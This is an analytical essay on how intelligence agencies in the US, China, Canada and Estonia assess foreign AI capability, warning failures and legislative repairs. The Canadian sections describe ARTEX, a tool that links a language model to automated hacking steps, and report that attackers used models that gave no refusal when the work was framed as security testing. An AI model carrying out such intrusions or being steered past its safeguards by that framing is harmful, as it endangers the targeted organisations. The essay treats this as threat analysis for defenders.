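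He concluded that China was less likely to sustain its rise than the usual measures suggest, that the American lead in AI would probably last, and that Washington should "keep calm". He also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on such questions from 1972 to 1995.

#### How well the premises hold up

The general point about growth is well supported, but the evidence on China is less solid, partly because it is old. The cloud figures are from 2018, and another of Ding's measures, a ranking of access to information technology that put China 83rd, is from 2017. Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, whereas SCSP wrote in 2025 that better Chinese models were being built into robots. Average ranks are also hard to interpret, because a gap of twenty places may reflect a large difference in ability,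 or a small one if many countries have similar scores.

One of his claims about models has not held up. He repeated a judgment from an article he wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Epoch AI later found that the lag since 2023 had never exceeded 14 months, and the estimates for 2026 are all under a year. That claim was about invention, though, and his argument about diffusion doesn't depend on it. If anything, the argument matters more when models are only months apart, because differences in use then account for more of the gap between the two countries.

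#### Does a narrow lead suffice for hackers?

Cyber operations are a harder case for Ding's argument. To break into foreign networks, a country needs a few hundred skilled people and one very good model, which has to spread only through their unit and not through thousands of modern factories. If the model finds an unknown flaw in software used worldwide, a Chinese unit may get into thousands of organizations despite China's low rank for cloud adoption.

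Ding anticipated part of this objection. He told the senators that his testimony was about economic competition and that assessments centered on innovation may rightly take priority for military power. He added that an army can field an advanced system quickly but be slow to adopt it across its branches. That reply works well for tanks and logistics but less well for a small hacking unit.

Diffusion also affects defense. Suppose 10,000 organizations in a country use the same program, and its maker releases a security fix. If 95 percent install the fix within a day, 500 remain open to attack, but if only half do, 5,000 remain, and the same attackers with the same model have ten times as many targets. The value of a narrow lead therefore depends on how quickly the other side's hospitals, banks and small companies adopt better defenses.

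While only the attacker knows about a flaw, defenders have no patch to install, and a narrow lead keeps its full value. Wide adoption also carries a risk that Ding's rankings don't measure. When a country's companies have moved most of their work to the cloud, foreign hackers have more to steal or disrupt, so America's strength in diffusion also makes it more vulnerable.

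## How China and US allies judge foreign AI

Governments outside the United States also judge foreign AI, but often want to know different things. China runs a large state system for finding foreign technology it can use. Canadian agencies mostly study what foreign hackers and propagandists could do to Canadians with AI. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about Estonia.

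### China's system for reading foreign science

China's intelligence services publish nothing like the American threat assessments, but Chinese documents describe in some detail how the state monitors foreign science and technology. William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang study this system at CSET. Their *China Access To Foreign Technology* (2019) traces it to the years just after 1949, when the new government set out to "leap past" basic research by acquiring results from abroad. China sends students overseas, invites foreign experts, and uses "cooperation societies" around the world to bring home talent and ideas. It also runs a literature monitoring service around the clock.

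Statutes dating to 1958 govern China's monitoring of foreign science. CSET estimates that about 100,000 people work on it, including people who collect open material, analysts and field operatives. They cover every field of science, but even if only one in a hundred followed AI, that would be 1,000 people. CSET credits the monitoring with helping China develop nuclear weapons.

According to CSET, American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, while China turns to them first. CSET suggests language may play a part, because the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information". Purpose probably matters more, because China tracks foreign technology partly to transfer it. An engineer who wants to reproduce a training method needs a detailed paper more than an estimate of how many months ahead the Americans are.

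Reading published papers is legal, and in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas called it "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort. Other governments worry more about the rest of that effort. Estonia's foreign intelligence service wrote in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party uses scientific collaboration to acquire Western technology, according to ERR News' *10 takeaways from Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service report 2025*. Canada's security service has warned that foreign spies target the universities and start-ups behind most Canadian AI innovation, Global News reported. Both warnings concern what China or other states might take, not how good their AI is.

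China has a larger system than the United States for collecting open material, but it may be less useful for frontier AI than its size suggests, because it can't collect research that companies don't publish. The United States has a more open rival to study, since most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. If the American accusations are right, distillation is one way Chinese companies make up for American secrecy.

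The Washington Times (2023) reported that Hannas told House lawmakers in 2023 that American monitoring of foreign science and technology was "frankly pathetic". He thought it was worse than useless, because token efforts gave the impression that someone was doing the job. Hannas knows the subject well, but his testimony also supported CSET's case that the government should spend money on a new national center for this work.

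### Candor, fundraising and display

Chinese authors who write about AI have the same mixture of motives. One who admits a weakness may be candid, may want funding to fix it, or may be writing for foreign readers.

Military experts in China disagree about DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation found that PLA experts regard it as an evolving architecture rather than a single product, and envision using it for everything from surveillance to command. Some powerful institutions support using it, but others are skeptical. This disagreement is some evidence of candor, because a campaign to impress foreigners would be unlikely to include the skeptics.

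Researchers' interest in funding is easier to see in a 2018 article from China's National University of Defense Technology, which Canadian intelligence later cited. The researchers stressed the value of using social media to weaken an opponent's morale and decision-making, and called for more research into exploiting Facebook and Twitter. They may have believed what they wrote, but researchers like them would also receive the funding for that work. Political pressure has a similar effect. In January 2019 Xi Jinping urged officials to explore using AI to guide public opinion, so anyone who praised the idea after that was also agreeing with him.

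Efforts to show off military AI are most obvious with hardware. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. Party officials promoted it as an early showcase of China's efforts to catch up with the United States, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times. The unveiling is good evidence of what officials wanted people to see, but not of how well the vehicle would work in mud, under jamming or under enemy fire.

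Analysts can compare what Chinese authors write with what their institutions buy. For example, a PLA engineer might write that military models run poorly on Chinese chips. That complaint is weaker evidence if the article ends with a request for a new chip program, but more believable if the engineer's laboratory then tries to buy American chips, as one PLA laboratory did when it asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s.

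Chinese readers also have difficulty interpreting American reports. The business site Huxiu published its translation of CNAS's 2026 report under a headline saying that American hawks had made a rare admission of losing on two fronts. CNAS was urging governments to respond to Chinese AI, so a warning about American losses supported its argument. A Chinese analyst who read that warning as a reluctant admission would overestimate China's position.

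Candid writing may also be getting harder to find. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of China's current science policy. If critical articles move to restricted journals while official announcements stay public, Chinese writers will seem more confident to outsiders even if their opinions haven't changed. Visiting China helps only partly. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues described China's AI industry in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) after attending a world AI conference in Shanghai, but speakers at these events know that foreigners are listening.

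### Canada's secret forecast of 2021

*China's Next-Generation Propaganda Machine Poses an Emerging Threat* is an unusually revealing allied estimate. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) finished this top secret assessment on October 20, 2021, and Canada released a censored version in September 2024 for its public inquiry into foreign interference.

CSIS wrote that Chinese companies were developing "smart" propaganda platforms for Communist Party officials. The software would spot unwelcome opinions before they spread, write tailored replies, and find the people most likely to believe them. Technical problems remained, but CSIS thought China would "most likely" solve them within five years, mostly with its own technology. It also thought Chinese actors might illicitly acquire technology from Canada and its allies.

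"Most likely" is a poor probability term because it can mean either "very probable" or "the most probable of several outcomes". The most probable outcome might have only a 40 percent chance if two others have 30 percent each.

CSIS marked its paragraphs by classification. The main forecast was secret, but nearly all the visible evidence for it is unclassified: Chinese patents and military articles, Xi's speech, and academic studies of Twitter. Censors removed several passages, so CSIS may also have had secret evidence.

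Some of the visible evidence is weak. To support its view that China would adopt the new tools widely, CSIS cited a study which found that Chinese offices could spend more than $6.6 billion in 2020 on monitoring and managing online opinion. That figure doesn't show what the spending would achieve, and it covers much more than AI. CSIS also argued that a few bots can have significant effects, because less than 1 percent of accounts had produced almost a third of the Twitter traffic about Brexit. This share of traffic doesn't show that the accounts changed anyone's vote.

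The five years ended in October 2026. CSIS had listed five obstacles, including writing convincingly for people in other cultures and creating fake accounts that don't look fake. Language models have largely removed the first and made the second much easier, so CSIS was right about them, although the visible text doesn't mention language models. Another obstacle was that Western social media companies delete fake accounts in bulk, which depends on company policy as much as on Chinese engineering. CSIS didn't say how to tell when the platforms would be "fully developed" or how to measure how many more people China would influence.

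Canada has since made a forecast that was easier to check. Before the 2025 federal election, its signals intelligence agency judged that China, Russia and Iran would "very likely" use AI to try to disrupt the vote but were unlikely to undermine its overall integrity, Global News reported. CSIS wrote in its public report for 2025 that a panel of officials had found that no observed incident materially affected Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. This supports the second part of the forecast, at least for the incidents officials noticed.

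### Canada and the ARTEX attacks

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, writes most of the country's public judgments about AI and hacking. Its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* draws on classified and public information available by September 20, 2024. The Centre judged that AI was "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to malicious cyber activity, and that well-resourced states were "very likely" using AI to analyze the large volumes of data they collect.

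The second judgment is about AI adoption by foreign intelligence services, a subject public estimates rarely cover. A signals intelligence agency would plausibly have its own evidence for it. But the center named no country in that judgment. It called China's cyber program "second to none" among Canada's adversaries without rating China's AI separately.

In October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) reported that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft links to China, had used a tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organizations. ARTEX connects to a language model and turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a series of hacking steps. In some cases the hackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, also described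 the hackers as state-sponsored.

The center wrote that the identity of one group mattered less than the arrival of a reusable framework for hacking on an industrial scale. This focus makes sense for an agency that protects Canadian networks, since a hospital needs the same defenses whoever attacks it. But this focus is less useful to an official who wants to know what China's hackers gain from AI.

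A month later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) added the center's own data. Of the infrastructure it had found worldwide for AI-enabled hacking tools, about 46 percent was associated with ARTEX, 28 percent with CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent with PentAGI. These shares don't measure how many attacks used each tool, since some servers attack more organizations than others. The center also knew of servers running ARTEX that had targeted Canadian organizations for several months, but it did not attribute this activity to anyone.

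Its caution was justified, because the developer had published ARTEX openly. People had copied it more than 12,000 times by October 8, when the developer closed the source code. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) linked ARTEX to financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which hackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. It also reported that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards when users presented the work as security testing. Criminals in any country could choose these models for the same reasons.

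On November 30, the Canadian government disclosed that it had detected intrusions into its networks by hackers who appeared to be using AI-enabled tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) does not attribute the intrusions to any state.

In October, the center also wrote that much of this activity was still noisy enough for good defenders to detect, but that it would "likely" become more targeted and harder to see. This forecast is difficult to check because if defenders detect fewer attacks next year, hackers may have become stealthier or may have attacked less.

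### Estonia questions DeepSeek

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested a Chinese model directly, as CAISI does, but for a different purpose. For *International Security and Estonia 2026*, published in February 2026, officials asked DeepSeek about Estonian history, Chinese diplomacy and the war in Ukraine. They sometimes compared its English and Chinese answers, or its answers with those of Western systems.

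DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 fairly neutrally but was more evasive about recent events. It usually refused to discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics lack effective status in international law, while Western systems summarized the remark in detail. When officials asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of the answer was Chinese government talking points.

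The Estonian service printed several of DeepSeek's answers, so readers can judge some of the evidence. It did not say how many questions it asked or which version of the model it used. Some of its conclusions also go beyond the evidence. DeepSeek sometimes wrote "we" when giving China's position, and the service took this as proof that the model copies its answers from official statements. But a model trained on many such statements could also write new sentences in the same style.

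The service concluded that Beijing aims to give people in the West a distorted view of the world. DeepSeek's answers are slanted, but Chinese rules require public chatbots in China to follow the official line, and DeepSeek may simply apply the same restrictions to foreign users. In the foreword, the service's director warned readers not to see a "cunning plan" behind every event, advice that was about Russia but applies here too.

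This is mainly a warning that DeepSeek is unsafe to rely on rather than a judgment of its capability, since a model can be badly slanted about Ukraine and still write excellent code. The service came closer to judging China's AI when it wrote that China wants to build the technology into cars, ports and power grids, but it didn't estimate how far China had got. It also warned that each question to DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI. This can apply only to questions sent to the company's servers, not to those put to a downloaded copy.

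### Shared evidence among allies

| Evidence or publication date | Service | Judgment | Visible evidence | Does it judge a state's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | CSIS | China will "most likely" overcome the obstacles to AI propaganda within five years | Mostly public | Yes, future performance |
| September 2024 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Well-resourced states "very likely" use AI to analyze bulk data | Classified and public sources, not itemized | Yes, adoption, but for no named state |
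| February 2026 | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | DeepSeek hides information and inserts propaganda | Its own questions to the model | Hardly, mainly an app warning |
| October 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | AI-enabled hacking will "likely" become harder to detect | The Storm-0940 case | No, hackers in general |

None of these judgments includes an estimate of how far China trails the United States. The agencies agree more on cyber operations. Canada and Britain judge that AI makes hackers more effective, and Canada and the United States rank China as the most active state cyber threat.

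Allies may use the same words to mean different probabilities. "Almost certainly" starts at 90 percent in Canada, but at 95 percent in the United States and Britain. A Canadian analyst who thinks something has a 92 percent chance should write "almost certainly", while an American with the same estimate should write "very likely".

Their agreement also comes partly from working together. Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, calls the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) the world's closest intelligence-sharing alliance. In June 2026 the five countries issued a joint advisory on AI and cybersecurity (Global News, *Five Eyes issue 'call to action'*, 2026). All five governments approved the text, but an analyst should count it as one judgment because the public can't see what each would have written alone.

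Private companies are another shared source. The Canadian center and the FBI both reported that some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours, and both footnoted the figure rather than presenting it as their own finding. The Canadian center credited Microsoft with linking ARTEX to Storm-0940, so Microsoft is probably the source of the figure too. In June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) wrote that it follows frontier AI partly by talking to AI companies and taking part in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organizations use a powerful model to secure software. This gives the center early information, but it also means the center and Anthropic may agree because one told the other.

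An agency that repeats a report may have checked it against secret evidence first. Suppose one report has raised the probability of a claim from 50 to 75 percent, and a second agency then agrees. If the second agency made an equally good check of its own, the probability rises to 90 percent. If it always repeats the first report, the probability stays at 75 percent. If it is equally likely to have checked or just repeated the report, the probability rises to about 81 percent. Readers could do this calculation much better if agencies marked which judgments they had confirmed for themselves.

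Canada's data on ARTEX servers are the clearest independent evidence on hacking in these publications, and they support the claim that hackers are using such tools widely, including against Canadians. But the center did not attribute the servers to anyone, so its data don't independently confirm that Chinese state hackers use ARTEX, and the public still depends mainly on Microsoft for evidence of that.

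## Warning, blind spots and attempts at repair

An intelligence agency can judge a rival's AI correctly and still fail to warn officials, who must read the judgment and believe it while there is still time to act. When a foreign model surprises a government, people often blame a "blind spot", a phrase that covers several problems with different remedies.

Strictly speaking, a blind spot is something that even the best analysts could not learn from the available sources. If a Chinese company trains a model in private, and no American agency has an informant there or any other view of the work, analysts will miss it. In a failure to analyze, analysts overlook or misread available evidence. In a failure to be heard, analysts are right, but decision-makers don't read the warning, doubt it or care more about something else.

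The House Homeland Security Committee opened its November 2026 report on Chinese AI by recalling a 2012 warning that many people ignored. The House Intelligence Committee had warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE directly threatened American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. More spies in China would not have helped, because the warning had already been given.

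The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022) credits American intelligence with warning the White House, Ukraine and allies of Russia's invasion months ahead. But an invasion is easier to detect in advance than a new AI model. Russia had to move troops, fuel and field hospitals to the border in view of satellites, while a company can finish training a model without moving anything.

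### DeepSeek's release as a test

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, the American chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In July, Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote that DeepSeek seemed to have caught many policymakers completely off guard. But he noted that some open sources had discussed its importance months earlier, and the company's own releases support his account.

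| Date | What DeepSeek made public | Time before Nvidia's fall |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2, an open-weight model so cheap to use that larger Chinese companies cut their prices | Almost nine months |
| November 20, 2024 | A preview of R1, which DeepSeek compared with OpenAI's o1-preview | About ten weeks |
| December 26, 2024 | V3, with a paper that put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million | One month |
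| January 20, 2025 | R1 itself, with its weights and a paper | One week |

DeepSeek was therefore not a blind spot. Outsiders couldn't measure the finished R1 before January 20, but the November preview gave them a good idea of its capability, and DeepSeek had said it would publish the weights. An analyst could have written in late November that DeepSeek would probably release an open-weight model close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model within three months.

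It is harder to say whether analysts or their readers were at fault. Guest was writing about policymakers, so his remark doesn't show what the intelligence agencies knew. The agencies may have missed DeepSeek, or they may have described it in classified reports that busy officials skipped. The public threat assessment of March 2025 did not mention the company, but it included only what the agencies chose to publish. If Just Security's account of the government's long-unpublished tests of R1 is right, the government clearly failed to distribute what it knew after the release.

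Hindsight also makes the early signs look clearer than they were. Suppose that in mid-2024 open sources had described 20 Chinese AI companies as important, and only one was going to cause a shock. An analyst who warned about all 20 would have been wrong 19 times, and officials would soon have stopped reading the warnings. The low price of V2 was a reason to watch DeepSeek more closely than the others. The November preview was a much better reason, but it came only ten weeks before the shock.

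Part of the shock came from investors' strong reaction to the $5.6 million cost figure, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier and which left out its previous research and experiments. An accurate forecast of R1's test scores would therefore not have predicted Nvidia's fall. Guest argued that more warning would help American leaders plan their responses. In this case, officials could have used the ten weeks to prepare a public explanation of what the model could do and what the cost figure left out.

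### What better analysis would not reveal

#### Unreleased models

The clearest blind spot is models that foreign companies have built but not released. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec has said that China has such models. The White House indirectly acknowledged the problem in the AI Action Plan when it told agencies to prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier projects, which suggests it thought the agencies didn't have enough.

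A warning based on testing a publicly released open-weight model comes late, because foreign hackers can download the model at the same time as American testers. When a company offers a model online before it publishes the weights, testers can get a small head start. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Four days is enough time to tell hospitals and banks to install overdue software updates, but not enough for them to replace old equipment.

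The US government also has a blind spot about AI developers at home. Oscar Delaney of IAPS wrote that the Action Plan asked for relatively little transparency from American developers, whose internal models he believed were ahead of those of adversaries. This blind spot is easier to fix than the one about China, because the government can require American companies to report.

#### Secret state projects

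A government could also build a frontier model itself, outside the companies that analysts watch. CSET's researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories build China's most capable systems. They had to qualify the claim because a well-hidden project would not appear in the public evidence.

Such a project would still need chips, electricity and people. But satellite images of a data center don't reveal whose models it is training. People may be harder to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly suspected a secret weapons program. The same clue would be weaker in AI, because companies now keep their methods private for commercial reasons.

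China probably has no secret project that is well ahead of its AI companies. The best engineers work for the companies, advanced chips are scarce in China, and asking a company for its unreleased model would cost the state much less than building its own. Confidence in this judgment has to be low because China would hide any evidence against it.

#### Military use of civilian models

The third gap concerns published models. If a PLA unit downloads one and runs it on its own network, it may leave no trace outsiders can find. PLA tenders reveal some of this activity, but only when a unit needs to buy something, and China has closed some of the databases that held these tenders.

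The House committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track, even though the committees could ask companies directly. An intelligence agency will have far more trouble finding out who uses these models in the PLA.

The US intelligence agencies publicly admitted a similar problem in their 2026 threat assessment, where they wrote that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make it harder to detect work on weapons of mass destruction. This was not an admission about AI, but the reasoning applies to AI even more strongly, because anyone can copy a model without shipping anything, while someone has to make and ship a fermenter that could produce a biological agent.

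American AI companies, rather than intelligence agencies, hold some of the information about hostile use, because they can see what foreign hackers ask their hosted models to do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the committee had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in engaging leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks. An agency without access to a company's records lacks information that already exists within the country, and an agreement to share it could remove that blind spot.

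#### Too few technical analysts

The shortage of technical analysts causes failures to analyze information an agency already has, although people often call it a blind spot too. An agency may have a Chinese paper on a new training method but nobody who understands why it matters. More specialists might have helped with DeepSeek in 2024, but they would not reveal a model that no source has described.

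The White House has acknowledged a shortage of AI talent across the federal government. Cara Labrador of IAPS praised the Action Plan's proposal to inventory the Pentagon's AI workforce and wanted the intelligence agencies to inventory theirs. She also proposed a reserve of outside experts who already have security clearances, because in a crisis the government can't wait months to hire and clear people. Such a reserve would have been useful in the week between R1's release and the fall in Nvidia's share price.

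In the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress required a count of the people in each intelligence agency who work on biotechnology threats, broken down by job, but the act's AI provisions require no such count. Without one, outsiders can't tell how serious the shortage of AI analysts is, and committee members may not know either.

### Do officials overrate or underrate Chinese AI?

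People usually cite DeepSeek as evidence that Americans underrate Chinese AI. Another example is Jeffrey Ding's 2023 claim that China was years behind in large language models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the Chinese industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on kinds of progress other than building the best models. American analysts who follow only model rankings could also miss a Chinese lead in one of these areas.

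People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses the United States of hyping a "China AI threat". The article draws on a Wired investigation of Build American AI, a nonprofit that promoted AI and stoked fears about China. The nonprofit is linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

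People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, so it has an interest in making American warnings look paid for. The Wired report is better evidence, because an American magazine has no such interest. But it concerns messages to the public and doesn't show that any intelligence analyst raised an estimate because of them.

The evidence on distillation supports a narrower charge of exaggeration. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, FBI and CISA called Chinese distillation "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". If Chinese companies gained a lot from it, some observers overrate what those companies could do without distillation, though not the models themselves.

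The people who talk about Chinese AI have incentives to err in both directions.

| Who | Reason to overrate Chinese AI | Reason to underrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | A missed threat brings more blame than a false alarm | Strong Chinese models may contradict their earlier judgments |
| American AI companies | A close race is an argument for lighter rules and government contracts | Investors like to hear that the American lead is safe |
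| Supporters of chip export controls | A close rival makes controls look urgent | A distant rival makes controls look successful |
| The Chinese government | Success brings prestige and customers | Alarm abroad brings new restrictions |

A person with something to gain may still be right, so the incentives don't show who is wrong. Knowing them is most useful when someone argues against their own interest, as when a supporter of export controls concedes that Chinese companies are catching up despite the controls.

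#### When a false alarm is reasonable

Some apparent exaggeration comes from the difference between estimating and warning. Suppose there is a probability p that a threat is real. Missing a real threat costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Warning is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

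If missing a threat would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, analysts should warn whenever the probability is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If they warned about many threats that each had a 10 percent chance of being real, about nine in ten of the warnings would be false. A critic who counted the false alarms would conclude that the analysts exaggerate, even though their probabilities were correct.

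Analysts can avoid much of this confusion by stating the probability along with the warning. On the official American scale, 10 percent is "very unlikely". An agency might write that China is very unlikely to have a secret model far ahead of the American ones, but that officials should prepare for one because the damage would be great. The confusion returns when an official repeats the warning without the probability.

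Analysts can also underestimate one layer of AI capability while overestimating another. The clearest public mistakes about model performance since 2023 were underestimates, and unreleased models could cause more. The risk of exaggeration is greater for military adoption, because much of the evidence consists of tenders for systems that may never have worked. The United States made that kind of error in the 1950s, when it overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles.

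### Repairs, 2020 to 2024

In September 2020 the House Intelligence Committee published the unclassified part of a review of the agencies' work on China. The review concluded that the agencies had not adapted enough to China's rise or to changes in technology. The committee wanted them to shift resources to work on China, use open sources more and hire people with technical skills.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021. Congress had created the temporary commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commission urged the intelligence agencies to give scientific and technical intelligence a higher priority, speed up security clearances, and be "AI-ready" by 2025. The 2025 target was about the agencies' own use of AI, so an agency could meet it without understanding Chinese AI any better.

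The CIA set up a mission center for China and another for technology in October 2021. They had been running for more than three years when DeepSeek released R1. The centers may have anticipated the release, but the CIA doesn't publish their work, so outsiders can't judge whether the reorganization helped.

Schmidt went on to chair the Special Competitive Studies Project, which in 2022 proposed a body specializing in open sources and a national center for economic and technological intelligence. The think tank argued that private companies sometimes gave policymakers analysis of breaking events before the agencies did. It also noted that these companies can choose work that shows off their strengths, so a few quick successes don't prove they would do better across all subjects. Neither proposed body appears in the section headings of the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 or the Senate's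 bill for 2027.

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It ordered a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. The review would help them catch spies in American laboratories, but it was less directly about assessing how good foreign models are. Its deadline fell after Biden left office, and it is unclear what the next administration did with it.

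### The AI Action Plan and its audit

The July 2025 Action Plan was more direct and ordered the collection and distribution of intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The text AGORA reproduces lists five participants: the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office.

The order covers both collection and distribution, so it could help with blind spots and with warnings that go unheard. But it has no deadline and doesn't define a frontier project. It also doesn't put one agency in charge, though many other items in the plan do, including the one on net assessments just before it. If five organizations share a task and none leads it, each can reasonably assume another is doing it.

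IAPS researchers raised other doubts when the plan came out. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders issued with it promoted American AI but did not cover the plan's security measures. She expected agencies with shrinking budgets and staffs to face hard choices. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that the plan mentioned CAISI 17 times, although Congress had never established the center in law and its survival had been in doubt until a few weeks earlier.

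The Wilson Center audited the plan as of August 27, 2026. It judged that the administration had delivered a public result on seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and outsiders could not verify the other 33. The published text includes no verdict on the order to collect intelligence.

An audit of public documents is a poor test of that order anyway. An agency can show that it followed most recommendations by publishing guidance or a call for proposals, but it would keep successful spying on a Chinese laboratory secret. The audit is more informative about model testing. The Wilson Center counted CAISI's published evaluations as real progress, but found that the public record did not yet show how agencies use them to make decisions about purchasing, critical infrastructure protection or other matters.

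### The intelligence acts for 2026 and 2027

In the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to develop a strategy for collecting, analyzing and distributing foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The strategy also had to cover sharing this intelligence with agencies that handle matters such as research and export controls. The director then had another 30 days to send Congress a copy, but the act doesn't require the director to publish the strategy.

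Several provisions concern the quality of analysis. Congress ordered yearly surveys of employees on whether bias or political pressure affects their work, and training on how to report such problems. The act's ban on DeepSeek has exceptions for research and national security, which matter because an agency cannot test a Chinese model without running it.

Congress also assigned tasks to a "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Intelligence Community", including setting standards for testing AI models. Seven months later, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that no law had created this position and that it was unclear whether anyone was filling it. Avril Haines had appointed such an officer when she was Director of National Intelligence. The act lets the current director choose someone else to set the testing standards, so that work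 could go ahead even if the position is vacant.

The Senate Intelligence Committee then wrote the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill for the same year on July 20. The table lists the proposals that most directly concern foreign AI.

| Proposal | Bill | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A three-year trial in which the NSA shares threat information with AI companies | Senate | Blind spots, if the companies also share what they see |
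| An intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of AI technology | Senate | Failure to be heard |
| Fellowships at technology companies for intelligence employees | Senate | Failure to analyze |
| Putting Directive 203's analytic standards into law | Senate | Failure to analyze |
| Budget and staff figures for open-source intelligence | House | Failure to analyze |
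| More money for access to frontier models | House | Mainly the agencies' own use of AI |

At most three of the Senate bill's eleven sections on AI concern foreign AI or what rivals do with American AI. Most of the others regulate how American agencies use AI, for instance in choosing targets for lethal strikes. Those rules are a reasonable subject for Congress, but they won't help anyone assess how capable a Chinese model is.

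The trial with AI companies addresses the gap that the senators had heard about. It is open only to companies that already supply AI to the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon, so it would exclude a developer without such a contract even if hackers were using its models heavily. The NSA would mostly give information to companies rather than receive it. In its accompanying report, the Senate Intelligence Committee therefore told the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to plan two-way exchanges that include academic researchers. Companies would take part voluntarily, so those with the most embarrassing information could withhold it.

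The export assessments would give intelligence analysts a fixed role in a decision that matters for Chinese AI. For each license, they would have to describe the buyer's links to China and Russia and judge what would happen if the technology leaked. As the bill is worded, if the Commerce Department granted 300 licenses a year, analysts would have to finish more than one assessment every working day, and most would probably become routine paperwork.

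Money is another constraint. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the fiscal year 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program was no larger than the previous year's. The Senate bill would cut the publicly disclosed budget of the account that supports ODNI by 16 percent, from $679 million to $568 million, and end an ODNI foreign-language program. Individual agencies could still train their own Chinese speakers. In its summary of the bill, the committee promised more resources for recruiting officers and collecting intelligence abroad. The senators would thus put more effort into collection, which can reduce blind spots, while shrinking the office that coordinates the agencies' joint judgments.

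The House bill partly restores the open-source intelligence reforms that Congress left out of the 2026 act, though their return is weak evidence that they will pass this time. The House Intelligence Committee wants to reduce duplicated work, train more specialists and study how AI could help collect open-source material.

Congress may again attach the intelligence act to the annual defense bill. As of mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill but only a committee had approved the Senate's, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

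The Senate's intelligence bill would also create a task force to look for signs that China is preparing to attack Taiwan. Neither committee has proposed a similar group for AI, though one would be easy to design. The group could agree in advance on events that would trigger an alert, such as a Chinese open-weight model completing the simulated company break-in nine times in ten attempts, compared with once for Kimi K3.
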